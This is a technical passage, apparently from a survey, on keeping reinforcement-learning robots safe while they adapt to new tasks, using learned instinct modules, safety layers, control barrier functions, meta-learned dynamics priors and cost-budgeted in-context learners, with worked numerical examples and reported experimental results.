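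2. The instinct outputs an action of its own, $a_I$, and a suppression signal $m$ with one number between 0 and 1 for each component of the action.
3. The agent carries out the mixture

$$a = m\odot a_p + (1-m)\odot a_I,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies component by component. A signal of 1 leaves the policy's choice alone and a signal of 0 replaces it. Suppose the policy proposes $(0.10, 0.04)$ with a hazard straight ahead, and the instinct outputs $m = (0.2, 1)$ and $a_I = (-0.05, 0)$. The first component becomes $0.02 - 0.04 = -0.02$ and the second stays at 0.04, so the robot backs away slightly and continues sideways.

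A genetic algorithm trains both networks. Each of its 480 candidates consists of instinct weights, starting weights for the policy, a noise level and a learning rate. On each of four tasks, a candidate's policy explores for 2,000 steps, updates its weights with PPO (a standard policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each change), and then runs once without noise. The algorithm discards the updated policy weights after each task. The candidate's score combines the reward from the noise-free runs with penalties for all violations during exploration, so selection favours agents that are safe while they learn. The algorithm produces the next generation by randomly changing the parameters of the best tenth of the candidates.

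Evolution takes the place of MAML's outer loop, and PPO takes the place of the inner loop. The instinct changes only between generations, so it stays fixed while the policy learns a new task. PPO uses the probability of the policy's own proposal, not of the mixture, so the policy learns as if the instinct were part of the environment.

The test used a flat world with four hazard zones and four possible goals. The agent starts in the centre and cannot sense which goal is correct. Its reward at each step is minus its distance to the correct goal, minus another 10 if it is in a hazard zone. The table gives averages over 20 repetitions, after one policy update.

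| Agent | Distance score (closer to 0 is better) | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved policy and instinct | −3.9 | 0.05 |
| Meta-learning without an instinct | −11.3 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | −13.3 | 75.9 |
| Evolved policy, instinct removed | −8.2 | 8.6 |
| Evolved instinct, random policy | −13.7 | 33.4 |

Meta-learning without an instinct was as safe as the full method, but on average it scored little better than an agent that stood still for all 20 steps of an episode, which would score about −12.7. The instinct let the agent approach its goals while staying equally safe.

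The last row matters most for the idea of a separate module. With a random policy, the instinct cut violations by more than half compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, but the remaining 33.4 is far above 0.05. Most of the safety came from a policy and an instinct that had evolved together. The test also used the same goals and hazards as evolution, so the experiment shows safe relearning but gives little evidence about new hazards.

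### An instinct that works with other policies

A year later, *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (Grbic and Risi, 2021) dropped the computationally intensive evolutionary loop and trained the instinct on a single task. The new instinct also receives the policy's proposed action as an input. The earlier instinct had evolved alongside its policy and could rely on how that policy behaved near hazards, but an instinct paired with an unfamiliar policy cannot. A single number $m$ now scales the whole action.

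Training has two stages, both in Safety Gym. A policy first learns to reach a goal in a world without hazards. The researchers then freeze this policy, add 24 hazards, and train the instinct with the reward

$$R = (1 - H h)\, m\, r\, D,$$

where $h$ is 1 inside a hazard and 0 elsewhere, $r$ is the progress towards the goal, $H = 100$ and $D = 15$. With $r = 0.01$ and $m = 0.9$, a safe step earns 0.135 and a step in a hazard earns about −13.4. Lowering $m$ to 0.1 shrinks these to 0.015 and about −1.5. The instinct therefore does best by staying inactive until a hazard is near. The published formula has a flaw, though. If the robot moves away from the goal inside a hazard, $r$ is negative and the two minus signs cancel, so the instinct earns a positive reward for a violation.

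Grbic and Risi then froze the instinct and attached it to a randomly initialized policy on two new tasks. In Buttons, the robot must press the correct one of four buttons among eight randomly placed hazards. In Push, it must cross a grid of 20 hazards and push a box to a goal. They compared this agent with two that had no instinct, one with an untrained policy and one with a policy pretrained on the first task. All three agents' rewards included a penalty for hazards.

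On Buttons, the median training run with the instinct had 608 collisions in about 64,500 episodes, or one per 106 episodes, and both baselines had far more. The agent with the instinct moved more carefully and earned slightly less reward on Buttons, and about the same on Push. The pretrained policy had already learned to avoid hazards, but its collisions rose sharply at times during training on Push because nothing stopped its exploratory noise from carrying it into the grid.

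The count excludes collisions during the instinct's training, which Grbic and Risi assume happens where mistakes are harmless, as in a simulator. They also assume that hazards look the same to the robot's sensors on every task. The tasks differed only in their rewards and layout, not in the robot's physics.

### Projecting an action onto a safety limit

The correction can also come from a formula. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, consider physical quantities that must stay below a limit $C$, such as the temperature in a data centre. A small network $g$ learns how the next value of the quantity depends on the action:

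$$c(s') \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a.$$

The prediction is a straight line in the action, although $g$ can vary with the state in complicated ways. A *safety layer* on top of the policy then finds the action closest to the proposal $a_p$ that keeps the predicted value within the limit. If at most one limit matters at a time, the answer is

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{c(s) + g^\top a_p - C}{g^\top g}\right\}, \qquad a^\ast = a_p - \lambda g .$$

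Suppose a robot drives near a slanted wall, and $c$ measures how close it is to the wall. At the wall, $c = 1$, and the limit is 0.9 to leave some margin. The current value of $c$ is 0.82, $g = (0.06, 0.08)$, and the policy proposes the velocity $(1, 1)$.

- The predicted next value is $0.82 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.96$, which exceeds the limit by 0.06.
- Since $g^\top g = 0.0036 + 0.0064 = 0.01$, the multiplier is $\lambda = 0.06/0.01 = 6$.
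- The corrected action is $(1,1) - 6\,(0.06, 0.08) = (0.64, 0.52)$.
- The new prediction is $0.82 + 0.0384 + 0.0416 = 0.90$, exactly at the limit.

The correction removes only motion towards the wall, so the robot's speed along the wall stays at 0.2. If the current value were 0.7, the prediction would be 0.84, $\lambda$ would be zero, and the proposal would pass unchanged.

Dalal and colleagues trained $g$ on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task. They tested the layer on four simulated tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship that had to stay inside walls. With the layer, none of the ten runs on any task violated a limit once policy training began. Agents trained with penalties in the reward instead violated limits many times, at every margin the researchers tried. On the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept hitting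 a wall, which ended the episode.

The layer predicts one step ahead, so it works when one action, or a few, can undo the danger. A heavy vehicle at speed may need to brake much earlier, so the limit must include enough slack to cover the braking distance. Barrier-function filters address this by also restricting how fast a system may approach the boundary. The formula can fail in a corner, where two limits matter at once, because it corrects for only one, although Dalal and colleagues report no such problem in their tests. They also trained a new $g$ for every task, so the method doesn't transfer what the agent learned about safety on other tasks.

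### MESA: a risk estimate that adapts to new dynamics

A frozen module cannot respond when the robot itself changes, for instance when a joint loses power. MESA, the method of Luo and colleagues, adapts the module as well. Its central part is a risk critic, which estimates the discounted probability of a future violation after taking action $a$ in state $s$. For a transition to $s'$, with $c = 1$ for a violation and 0 otherwise, the critic's training target is

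$$c + (1-c)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\, Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a').$$

In most of the experiments $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 0.8, and the agent tolerates a risk of up to 0.1 or 0.3. A certain violation ten steps away has a risk of $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$, while one eleven steps away has a risk of 0.086. With a threshold of 0.1, the critic therefore gives at most about ten steps' warning.

The first of MESA's three phases uses only logged data from environments with different dynamics. It applies MAML to the critic, using prediction error instead of reward and taking one inner gradient step per environment.

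In the second phase, the critic takes up to 500 gradient steps on a small data set from the new environment. MESA trains a *recovery policy*, without MAML, to choose the actions with the lowest predicted risk.

The agent starts to learn its task in the third phase. An ordinary task policy proposes each action, and the agent carries it out if the predicted risk is at or below the threshold. Otherwise the recovery policy acts. The critic and the recovery policy continue to learn during this phase, because the risk of an action depends on how the agent behaves afterwards. MESA's module is therefore separate from the task policy but still changes, learning from violations rather than task rewards.

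Luo and colleagues tested MESA on five simulated robots. The equations of motion vary in the two navigation environments. In the other three, the designers changed the length of a pole or cut the power to one joint.

| Environment | Training data sets | Transitions in each | Transitions from the new environment | Violations among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 20–25 | 10,000 | about 100 | 15 |
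| Navigation 2 | 20–25 | 10,000 | about 200 | 36 |
| Cartpole, new pole length | 20 | about 20,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| HalfCheetah, disabled joint | 4 | about 400,000 | 40,000 | 2,400 |
| Ant, disabled joint | 3 | about 400,000 | 40,000 | 11,200 |

MESA reduced violations by up to a factor of two compared with earlier methods, with similar task performance, over five runs per method. The most informative baseline trained the same critic on the pooled data without MAML, then fine-tuned it. This did almost as well as MESA on the navigation tasks. Luo and colleagues suggest that the safe behaviours there hardly depend on the dynamics, so a shared critic is enough. MESA's advantage was largest on HalfCheetah and Ant, where losing a different joint changes which movements cause a fall. CARL, an earlier method that plans with a learned dynamics model, also had few violations on these two robots,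 but mainly because it made little progress.

The reported violations are counted from the third phase on, so they exclude those in the table's last column, which a random policy caused while collecting the data. Collecting less data would reduce these excluded violations. On HalfCheetah, MESA worked nearly as well with a quarter of the data (ten episodes) but got worse with an eighth.

Luo and colleagues also tested a type of fault that was missing from the training data. The critic had trained on joints with no power, while the test robot's joints had 50% to 95% of their normal maximum power. MESA again had fewer violations than the pooled critic and performed the task better.

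### When does a separate module block too much?

A safety filter need not reduce the reward an agent can earn, though designers often worry that it will. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* for a perfect filter, which replaces every action that could take the agent out of the largest set of states where it can stay safe forever, and leaves all other actions alone. This filter never changes the actions of a safe policy, so the best safe policy remains available. Whatever the agent learns behind the filter is also safe, so the best policy behind the filter earns as much as the best safe policy.

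Lost reward must come from imperfections, such as blocking safe actions. Oh and colleagues add that one filter can serve many tasks only if the dynamics and the unsafe states stay the same. In meta-reinforcement learning, these often vary. Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at 2 metres per second. On a dry floor it can brake at 4 m/s² and needs half a metre to stop, while on a wet floor it can brake at only 1 m/s² and needs 2 metres. A module trained on dry floors would brake half a metre from the wall, so on a wet floor the robot would hit it at about 1.7 metres per second. A module trained on wet floors would be safe on both, but on a dry floor it would make the robot start braking four times as far from every wall as necessary.

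Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) found a milder form of this problem in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*. Their network predicts how many steps away the nearest unsafe state is, and the policy receives the prediction as an extra input. They trained the network on a Safety Gym task with buttons and transferred it to one with a goal. With the network frozen, the agent met its cost limit sooner than it otherwise would have, but it ended up performing worse than with a network trained on the goal task, because the unsafe states were in different places. Fine-tuning the network closed the gap and kept the early benefit, which supports letting the module adapt, as MESA does.

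### Modules that allow for their own errors

Freezing a module protects it from the policy's updates, but those updates can still lead the robot into situations where the module is unreliable. In Oh and colleagues' experiments with a simulated car, a filter that relied on a learned safety value did not prevent every violation. A second filter, which simulated each proposed action followed by an emergency stop, had no violations in five runs on each of two tasks. This second filter needs an accurate simulator and a known safe state, which for the car is standing still.

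Where neither is available, the module can intervene when its own estimate is uncertain. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) uses a recovery policy much as MESA does, but the robot switches to it if the critic predicts a high risk or has too little similar data. Shithil and Liu measured how well critics separate safe from unsafe runs, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. In a simulated block-moving task, changing the appearance and layout lowered an ordinary critic's score from 0.85 to 0.66 and SEVI's from 0.93 to 0.80.

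SEVI is also one of the few such methods with results from a physical robot. An arm learned to plug in a USB connector in three separate three-hour sessions. The average number of unsafe events per session fell from 35 with the ordinary critic to 15 with SEVI's, and the final success rate rose from 68% to 83%. Most of the reduction in unsafe events came from the uncertainty trigger, since there were 32 without it. But when the researchers added distracting objects and moved the cables, SEVI's critic caught only 57% of unsafe runs. Shithil and Liu trained and tested on one task at a time, so their results do not show whether the module would transfer to another task.

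A safety module can become less restrictive as it learns. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter to avoid both failures and states where a learned model of the dynamics is uncertain. As the robot collects data, the uncertain region shrinks and the filter blocks fewer actions. The paper reports about a hundredth as many failures as established methods on simulated cart-pole and walking tasks. A module that keeps learning can also stop recognizing dangers it learned earlier, so *FAITH* (2026) keeps earlier unsafe transitions in the module's training data while the task policy changes.

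Keeping safety in a separate module also avoids retraining the policy. In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), a robotic hand must turn objects without dropping them. The researchers froze the hand's policies and trained a filter that adds small corrections to their actions. Making the policies safer by raising the penalty for drops would have meant retraining each one for about 28 to 30 hours per object.

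All of these modules need a safe action to replace a dangerous one. Shithil and Liu's recovery policy learned from 200 recoveries that people demonstrated by remote control. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which studies learning alongside a frozen recovery policy in simulation, reports that safety and reward are hardest to reconcile when the recovery policy often fails.

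## How do learned dynamics models and barrier functions keep adaptive control safe?

Dalal and colleagues' safety layer needs a new network for every task to predict the effects of actions. A model-based agent can reuse most of what it learns about these effects across tasks. During meta-training it learns which factors tend to appear in the dynamics, such as extra inertia or a sideways push. On a new task it only has to estimate how strong each factor is. The controller then picks actions that are safe for every value within the estimate's margin of error.

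### Adapting only the last layer

Lew, Sharma and colleagues developed this approach in *Safe Active Dynamics Learning and Control*. They write the next state as

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,u_t) + g(x_t,u_t) + \epsilon_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the action, $f$ is a known model, $g$ is the unknown part that differs between tasks, and $\epsilon_t$ is bounded noise. For a robot that carries cargo, $f$ could describe the robot with a typical load and $g$ the effect of the actual one. The agent models each component of $g$ as a weighted sum of features, $\theta^\top\phi(x,u)$, and a neural network computes the features $\phi$.

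Meta-training fits the network and a Gaussian prior for the weights to recorded trajectories from many tasks. The prior has mean $\bar\theta_0$ and covariance $\sigma^2\Lambda_0^{-1}$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level and a larger precision matrix $\Lambda_0$ means a narrower prior. Training scores the model on how well it predicts each state from the earlier part of the same trajectory, which favours features whose weights the agent can estimate quickly.

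On a new task the network stays fixed and only the weights $\theta$, its last layer, change. Let $y_k$ be the difference between the observed next state and the prediction of $f$, and let $\phi_k$ be the features at step $k$. After $t$ transitions, Bayesian linear regression gives

$$\Lambda_t = \Lambda_0 + \sum_{k}\phi_k\phi_k^\top, \qquad \bar\theta_t = \Lambda_t^{-1}\Big(\Lambda_0\bar\theta_0 + \sum_k \phi_k y_k\Big).$$

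This update has an exact solution, whereas gradient steps on a whole network may end at a poor one, which makes guarantees hard to prove. Lew and colleagues prove that the true weights lie in the *confidence set*

$$\sqrt{(\theta-\bar\theta_t)^\top\Lambda_t(\theta-\bar\theta_t)} \;\le\; \beta_t,$$

$$\beta_t = \sigma\left[\sqrt{2\ln\frac{\sqrt{\det\Lambda_t/\det\Lambda_0}}{\delta'}} + \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\max}(\Lambda_0)}{\lambda_{\min}(\Lambda_t)}\,\chi^2_d(1-\delta')}\,\right].$$

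Here $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues, $d$ is the number of features, and $\chi^2_d(p)$ is the $p$-th quantile of the chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. With $n$ state components and $\delta' = \delta/(2n)$, all the sets contain the true weights at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The proof assumes that the features can represent the true dynamics of every task and that the prior is wide enough to cover the true weights with the stated probability. A designer can test both assumptions on held-out trajectories before deployment.

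Suppose the only unknown is a steady drift $\theta$, so there is one feature, equal to 1, and each observation adds 1 to $\Lambda$. Let $\sigma = 0.09$, $\Lambda_0 = 1$, $\delta = 0.1$ and the prior mean be 0.2. The initial confidence set is then $0.2 \pm 0.4$. After 40 observations that also average 0.2, it shrinks to about $0.2 \pm 0.05$. An ordinary 90% interval would start narrower, at $\pm 0.15$, but would apply only to a single moment.

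### Exploring until a safe plan exists

While the confidence set is wide, there may be no plan that reaches the goal safely for all the dynamics in it. The algorithm of Lew and colleagues, called SEELS, therefore explores first. It requires a region where the robot starts and a simple controller that can keep the robot there on every possible task. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. It looks for a sequence of actions that avoids all obstacles and ends at the goal for every model in the confidence set. If it finds one, it carries it out.
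2. Otherwise, it plans an exploratory movement that avoids all obstacles for every model in the set and ends back in the starting region.
3. It updates the last layer with the new data and tries again.

Among the safe exploratory movements, the agent prefers those that visit states with a high information score, which is $\tfrac12\ln(1+\phi^\top\Lambda_t^{-1}\phi)$ summed over the state components. In the drift example, the score is 0.35 for the first observation and 0.012 for the forty-first.

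The safety theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the robot never violates a constraint, however long it explores. If a safe plan to the goal eventually exists, the robot also reaches it. The guarantee covers the whole run because it depends on a single event, that the true weights stay inside the confidence sets. A planner that only limits the risk of each step has no such guarantee, because its risks add up over a long run.

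SEELS heads for the goal as soon as it finds a safe plan. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) describes a method that explores more thoroughly, until the uncertainty is below a chosen tolerance at every state and action the agent can safely reach.

Lew and colleagues tested SEELS on a simulated spacecraft that moves in a plane and transports cargo past obstacles. The total mass varied from 25 to 60 kg, and the cargo shifted the centre of mass by up to 7.5 cm in each direction. The table gives results from 250 random problems at the higher of two noise levels. Success means the spacecraft met every constraint and reached the goal.

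| Planner | Success rate the theorem requires | Avoided obstacles | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEELS, $\delta = 0.1$ | 90% | 92.4% | 90.0% |
| SEELS, $\delta = 0.2$ | 80% | 91.6% | 89.6% |
| SEELS, $\delta = 0.5$ | 50% | 87.6% | 82.8% |
| SEELS with random features, $\delta = 0.1$ | 90% | 84.0% | 54.4% |
| Best estimate only, no confidence set | None | 58.8% | 37.2% |

Lew and colleagues attribute the random features' low success rate to their inability to represent the dynamics, since the random features also had a calibrated prior. This is good evidence for meta-learning the features. However, the theorem does not strictly cover the software, because SEELS uses a finite sample of models to estimate where the robot might go and can miss extreme cases.

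The researchers also ran SEELS on a 16 kg robot that floats on air bearings over a granite table. In one run the robot first applied almost no force, to measure the tilt of the table. It then made two stronger movements to learn its inertia before travelling to the goal, and it met every constraint. In some other runs the model adapted wrongly because of noise and differences from the simulator, or the gas tanks ran low. The robot then found no safe plan to the goal and kept exploring near its starting point.

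### Control barrier functions

Planning whole trajectories is slow. On the floating robot, SEELS took about five seconds to compute its exploratory plans while a simple controller held the robot in place. A *control barrier function* gives a condition on only the current action, so a controller can check that condition many times a second.

The barrier function $h(x)$ is zero or positive at safe states and negative at unsafe ones. The controller must satisfy

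$$\dot h \ge -\kappa h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The robot may approach the boundary quickly from far away, must slow down as it gets closer, and may not move outwards at the boundary itself. If the condition always holds, $h$ never falls below $h(0)\,e^{-\kappa t}$, so a robot that starts safe stays safe. This is a state-wise constraint, unlike a cost budget.

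Suppose a robot moves along a line towards a wall at $x = 1$. Its velocity is $\dot x = \theta + u$, where $u$ is the velocity it commands and $\theta$ is an unknown drift. With $h = 1 - x$, the rate of change is $\dot h = -\theta - u$. At $x = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 1$, the condition becomes

$$-\theta - u \ge -0.5, \qquad\text{or}\qquad u \le 0.5 - \theta.$$

The robot must satisfy this condition for the largest drift in its confidence set. If the estimate is $0.2 \pm 0.4$, the largest drift is 0.6 and $u$ can be at most $-0.1$, so the robot must push away from the wall. Once adaptation narrows the estimate to $0.2 \pm 0.05$, the largest drift is 0.25 and $u$ can be as high as 0.25.

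In general, a safety filter takes the action $u_{\text{ref}}$ that a policy proposes and finds the closest action that meets the condition. For dynamics $\dot x = f(x) + G(x)u + d(x)$ with an unknown part $d$, it solves

$$\min_{u}\ \|u - u_{\text{ref}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h^\top\big(f + G u + \hat d\,\big) - e \;\ge\; -\kappa h,$$

together with any limits on $u$. Here $\hat d$ is the estimate of $d$, and $e$ is the largest error that this estimate could cause in $\dot h$. The objective is quadratic and the constraint is linear in $u$, which makes this a *quadratic program*, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. In the example, $\hat d = 0.2$ and $e$ falls from 0.4 to 0.05. If the policy proposes 0.4, the filter returns $-0.1$ before adaptation and 0.25 afterwards.

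Uncertainty also limits how far the robot can go. If the true drift is 0.2 and the policy always pushes towards the wall, the robot comes to rest at $x = 0.6$ with the wide estimate and at $x = 0.95$ with the narrow one.

### What the barrier guarantee requires

The filter keeps the robot safe only if the confidence set is calibrated, the barrier function is valid and the quadratic program has a solution. In the example, if the true drift were 0.3, it would lie outside the narrow set, and the robot would stop at $x = 1.05$, beyond the wall.

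The program can lack a solution when actuators are weak. If the robot can command at most 0.5 in reverse, the wide estimate gives the condition $u \le h - 0.6$, which no available action satisfies once $x$ exceeds 0.9. With the narrow estimate, even a robot at the wall only needs $u \le -0.25$, which it can command. Faster adaptation therefore makes the program more likely to have a solution, as well as less restrictive.

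A barrier function is valid if every state it classifies as safe has some available action that meets the condition. Distance to a wall alone is not a valid barrier for a vehicle that controls its acceleration, because the vehicle may already be going too fast to stop in time. One remedy is to subtract the braking distance. The robot in the earlier braking example needs 0.5 metres to stop on a dry floor and 2 metres on a wet one, so at 1 metre from the wall, $h = 0.5$ on the dry floor and $h = -1$ on the wet one. A barrier that is valid on one task can therefore be invalid on another.

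A very cautious barrier could avoid this, but its needlessly small safe set would make the filter intervene earlier and more often. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) describes a network that supplies a new barrier for each environment as the robot observes it. However, each observation replaces the barrier, which can suddenly shrink the predicted safe set.

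### A meta-learned error bound inside the filter

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Assisted Probabilistic Safe Adaptive Control With Meta-Bayesian Learning*, combine last-layer adaptation with a barrier function. Their model predicts only the effect of the unknown dynamics on $\dot h$. This is a single number however many dimensions the state has. If the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, the filter requires

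$$\nabla h^\top(f + Gu) + \mu - \beta s \ge -\kappa h .$$

They prove that a large enough $\beta$ keeps the system safe with a chosen probability, but concede that the required value is too conservative in practice and use 1.96 instead. For a model with ten features and a failure parameter of 0.05, their formula gives about 6.7 before any data arrive, if the prior treats all features alike. The theorem therefore does not cover their experiments. A value of 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence at one moment, which is weaker than 95% confidence over a whole run.

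In the experiments, a controller steers a simulated point around obstacles to a target. The meta-learned model was trained on 20 tasks with 30 samples each, with disturbance strengths ranging from 0.5 to 2.5, and then received 20 samples from a safe trajectory on the test task. The safety filter using this model followed a path closer to that of a controller with perfect knowledge than did a worst-case filter or a filter that learned from the test task alone. With three obstacles and no further samples, only the meta-learned filter, of the three, found a path to the target. It also outperformed the other two when the obstacle had a radius of 1.2, outside the training range of 0.2 to 1.0.

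These examples each illustrate a single test task and don't give a violation rate over many runs. They mainly show that meta-learning reduces unnecessary caution. The method also assumes that the effect of the action, $G$, is known, so it would not cover a change in load that makes a motor less effective.

### Adaptive filters without meta-learning

Two filters from 2026 adapt to new dynamics without a meta-learned model, and both have results from physical robots.

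*LBA-CBF* (AL-Sunni, Radu and colleagues, 2026) gives the robot a large bank of candidate models. At every step, the filter adds up each candidate's prediction errors over a short window, such as the last five transitions. It keeps the candidates whose total error is within a tolerance of the lowest and requires an action that meets the barrier condition for all of them. If three candidates have errors of 0.010, 0.014 and 0.050, a tolerance of 0.01 removes only the last. A tolerance of zero normally leaves just the best-fitting model.

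In a simulation, a quadrotor carrying an unknown load that raised its mass by 30% flew through five gates while the wind repeatedly reversed. The bank held 11,341 combinations of wind, drag and load. The quadrotor flew from the same 26 starting points with each filter.

| Filter | Safe | Reached goal | Safe and reached goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the true dynamics | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LBA-CBF | 100% | 100% | 100% |
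| Adaptive with a robustness margin | 88% | 100% | 88% |
| $\mathcal L_1$ adaptive | 69% | 92% | 62% |
| Disturbance observer | 62% | 100% | 62% |
| Worst-case | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed model | 46% | 0% | 0% |

The worst-case filter was safe only because the quadrotor climbed out of the arena within 0.35 seconds and never came back. The three adaptive baselines collided only after the filter's optimization problem had become infeasible near an obstacle. The software then applied the unfiltered command, so the choice of fallback contributed to the collisions. LBA-CBF had a further advantage because these baselines treated the disturbance as an extra force and did not model how the load weakens the response to thrust.

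LBA-CBF kept a small physical quadrotor clear of an obstacle in all eight flights past a fan. The same filter with a fixed model failed in six of eight.

The LBA-CBF theorem requires the bank to contain a candidate at least as pessimistic about the barrier as the true dynamics, and a tolerance large enough to keep that candidate. AL-Sunni and colleagues choose the tolerance by experiment, and their main results use a tolerance of zero, which may discard the candidate. A tolerance of 0.05 increased the median closest distance to an obstacle from 16.7 to 26.7 cm. The bank also grows quickly, since a sixth unknown property with six possible values would multiply the number of models by six. A meta-learned model doesn't need a list of candidates.

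Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, train a neural network in flight on the difference between the motion the known model predicts and the robot's actual motion. They retrain the network twice a second, update its error bound ten times a second and solve the barrier program 100 times a second. The bound comes from conformal prediction, which takes a high quantile of the network's recorded errors and gives recent errors more weight. They demonstrated the method on a 38-gram quadrotor that flew a figure of eight between two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second.

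Pan and colleagues present the lack of pre-training as an advantage, since data from earlier flights may not match the new conditions. But without pre-training, the robot also starts without an error bound. If each error has 99% of the weight of the one recorded after it, their formula gives no finite 95% bound until the robot has recorded 22 errors. A meta-learned prior gives a bound from the first step, provided the new task resembles the earlier ones.

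### CASRL: two models for one plan

CASRL, the method of *Context-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Environments*, plans by sampling possible futures from an adapted model and does not use a barrier function. Like SEELS, it adds a learned correction to a known prior model. The correction comes from an attentive neural process, a network that turns the transitions seen so far in an episode into a distribution over possible predictions. The agent scores each plan by its worst sampled outcomes, carries out the first action of the best plan, and plans again.

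The correction is unreliable early in training, so CASRL also checks every plan against the prior model alone and penalizes the plan if either model predicts a violation. The penalty for one predicted violation is at least the highest reward per step times the length of the task, but CASRL has no theorem guaranteeing safety. Because violations are penalized rather than forbidden, the agent can still choose an action when every plan looks unsafe.

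The tests used a cart that must swing up a pole without letting it turn too far, and a simulated robot arm that must bring medicine to a patient's mouth without touching the patient. For the cart, the prior model came from a single setup with a pole length of 0.6 metres and masses of 0.6 kg. The agent then adapted to pole lengths of 0.2 to 1.0 metres and masses of 0.2 to 1.0 kg. For the arm, the prior model assumed a patient who kept still.

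Over ten random seeds, CASRL had fewer violations and higher rewards than a dynamics model trained with MAML. Checking plans against the prior model reduced violations with little loss of reward. On the cart and pole, most remaining violations happened at extreme combinations of length and mass, where the dynamics differed most from the prior model. With the arm, they happened mostly when the patient's head moved forward quickly. These violations occurred even though the agent had trained across the whole range of tasks.

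### Meta-learned priors for safe Bayesian optimization

Some machines already have a controller and only need good values for a few settings, such as how strongly a motor responds to an error in position. *Safe Bayesian optimization* tries one combination of settings at a time. It uses a probabilistic model to predict the performance and safety of untested combinations, and tries only those that are safe even under a pessimistic prediction. For example, if vibration must stay below 10, a combination with a predicted vibration of $8 \pm 1$ is allowed, but one with $7 \pm 4$ is not, because its vibration could reach 11.

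The width of these intervals depends on the prior, which encodes how quickly vibration can change between similar settings. A prior that is too smooth makes the intervals too narrow, so the search may try a dangerous setting, while one that is too rough limits the search to tiny steps. Rothfuss, Koenig and colleagues (2022), in *Meta-Learning Priors for Safe Bayesian Optimization*, learn the prior from offline data instead of leaving it to the designer.

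These methods build on F-PACOH, a method from *Meta-Learning Reliable Priors in the Function Space* that trains the prior to have high uncertainty wherever the meta-training data are sparse. An ordinary meta-learned prior could give narrow confidence intervals for settings those data didn't cover, and a safe search would then rely on intervals that no evidence supports.

Rothfuss and colleagues found that the meta-learned priors helped safe optimization converge faster and still remain safe on benchmark functions and a high-precision motion system. The approach suits controllers with a few settings better than neural network policies with thousands of weights, because each trial tests only one combination of values.

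## Can an agent stay within budget by reading its own history, without weight updates?

In *in-context reinforcement learning*, the agent's behaviour on a new task changes only because its record of the task grows, whereas most of the methods so far update something such as the policy's weights, a belief or a model of the dynamics. A sequence model, usually a transformer, takes the current state $s$ and the history $H$ of states, actions, rewards and costs on the task so far, and outputs probabilities for the next action, $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, H)$. The weights $\theta$ stay fixed after meta-training. The history carries over between episodes, so if a robot hits an obstacle in its first episode, that collision is part of the network's input in the second.

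A common explanation is that the network learns to run a learning algorithm as part of its ordinary computation. *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (2026) gives a small example without costs. It trains a transformer only on random decision problems, then tests it with frozen weights on a 3×3 grid with a cliff. Every 20 steps, the transformer reads the record of those steps and outputs new parameters for a simple policy. After 100 rounds, the policy reaches the goal in 4.56 steps on average, compared with 4.50 for the best possible policy and 52.84 for random moves.

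Moeini and colleagues presented SCARED (Safe Contextual Adaptive Reinforcement via Exact-penalty Dual) at ICML 2026. It was the first method to add a cost limit to agents that adapt by reading their own history, without weight updates.

### A limit on every episode

Let $R_k$ and $C_k$ be the total reward and cost of episode $k$ on a new task, and let $d$ be the budget. SCARED's objective is

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^K R_k\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C_k] \le d \;\text{ for every } k = 1,\dots,K.$$

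The reward is a sum over episodes, so the agent can accept a poor first episode if what it learns there increases later rewards. The cost limit applies to each episode separately, so a low cost in the tenth episode cannot make up for exceeding the limit in the first.

The network also receives the remaining budget, called the *cost-to-go*, as an input. It starts each episode at $d$ and falls by each cost the agent incurs. With a budget of 10, the input is 7 after the agent hits three obstacles at a cost of 1 each. During meta-training, SCARED draws a new budget with each new task, from 1 to 15 in the grid world and from 10 to 50 in the navigation tasks. The network can therefore learn how much risk suits each budget, and a user can change the budget at test time without retraining.

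### One multiplier that counts only overspending

The standard Lagrangian approach would give each of the $K$ limits its own multiplier. The designer would then have to fix the number of episodes in advance (50 in the grid world). If some training runs contained fewer episodes, the multipliers for the late episodes would get fewer updates, which makes training unstable. All the limits also apply to the same cost, so there is little reason to weight them differently.

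A single multiplier avoids these problems, but applying it to the sum of the differences $C_k - d$ would let episodes cancel each other out, as tasks do in the task-averaged violation. Suppose three episodes cost 12, 8 and 4 under a budget of 10:

| Episode | Cost | Difference from budget | Overspending only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | −6 | 0 |
| Sum | 24 | −6 | 2 |

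The differences add up to −6, which hides the violation in the first episode. The agent would also gain as much from an unnecessary cut in the third episode's cost, from 4 to 3, as from cutting the first episode's cost from 12 to 11.

SCARED therefore penalizes only the positive part of each difference, written $[x]_+ = \max\{x, 0\}$. It alternates between two updates:

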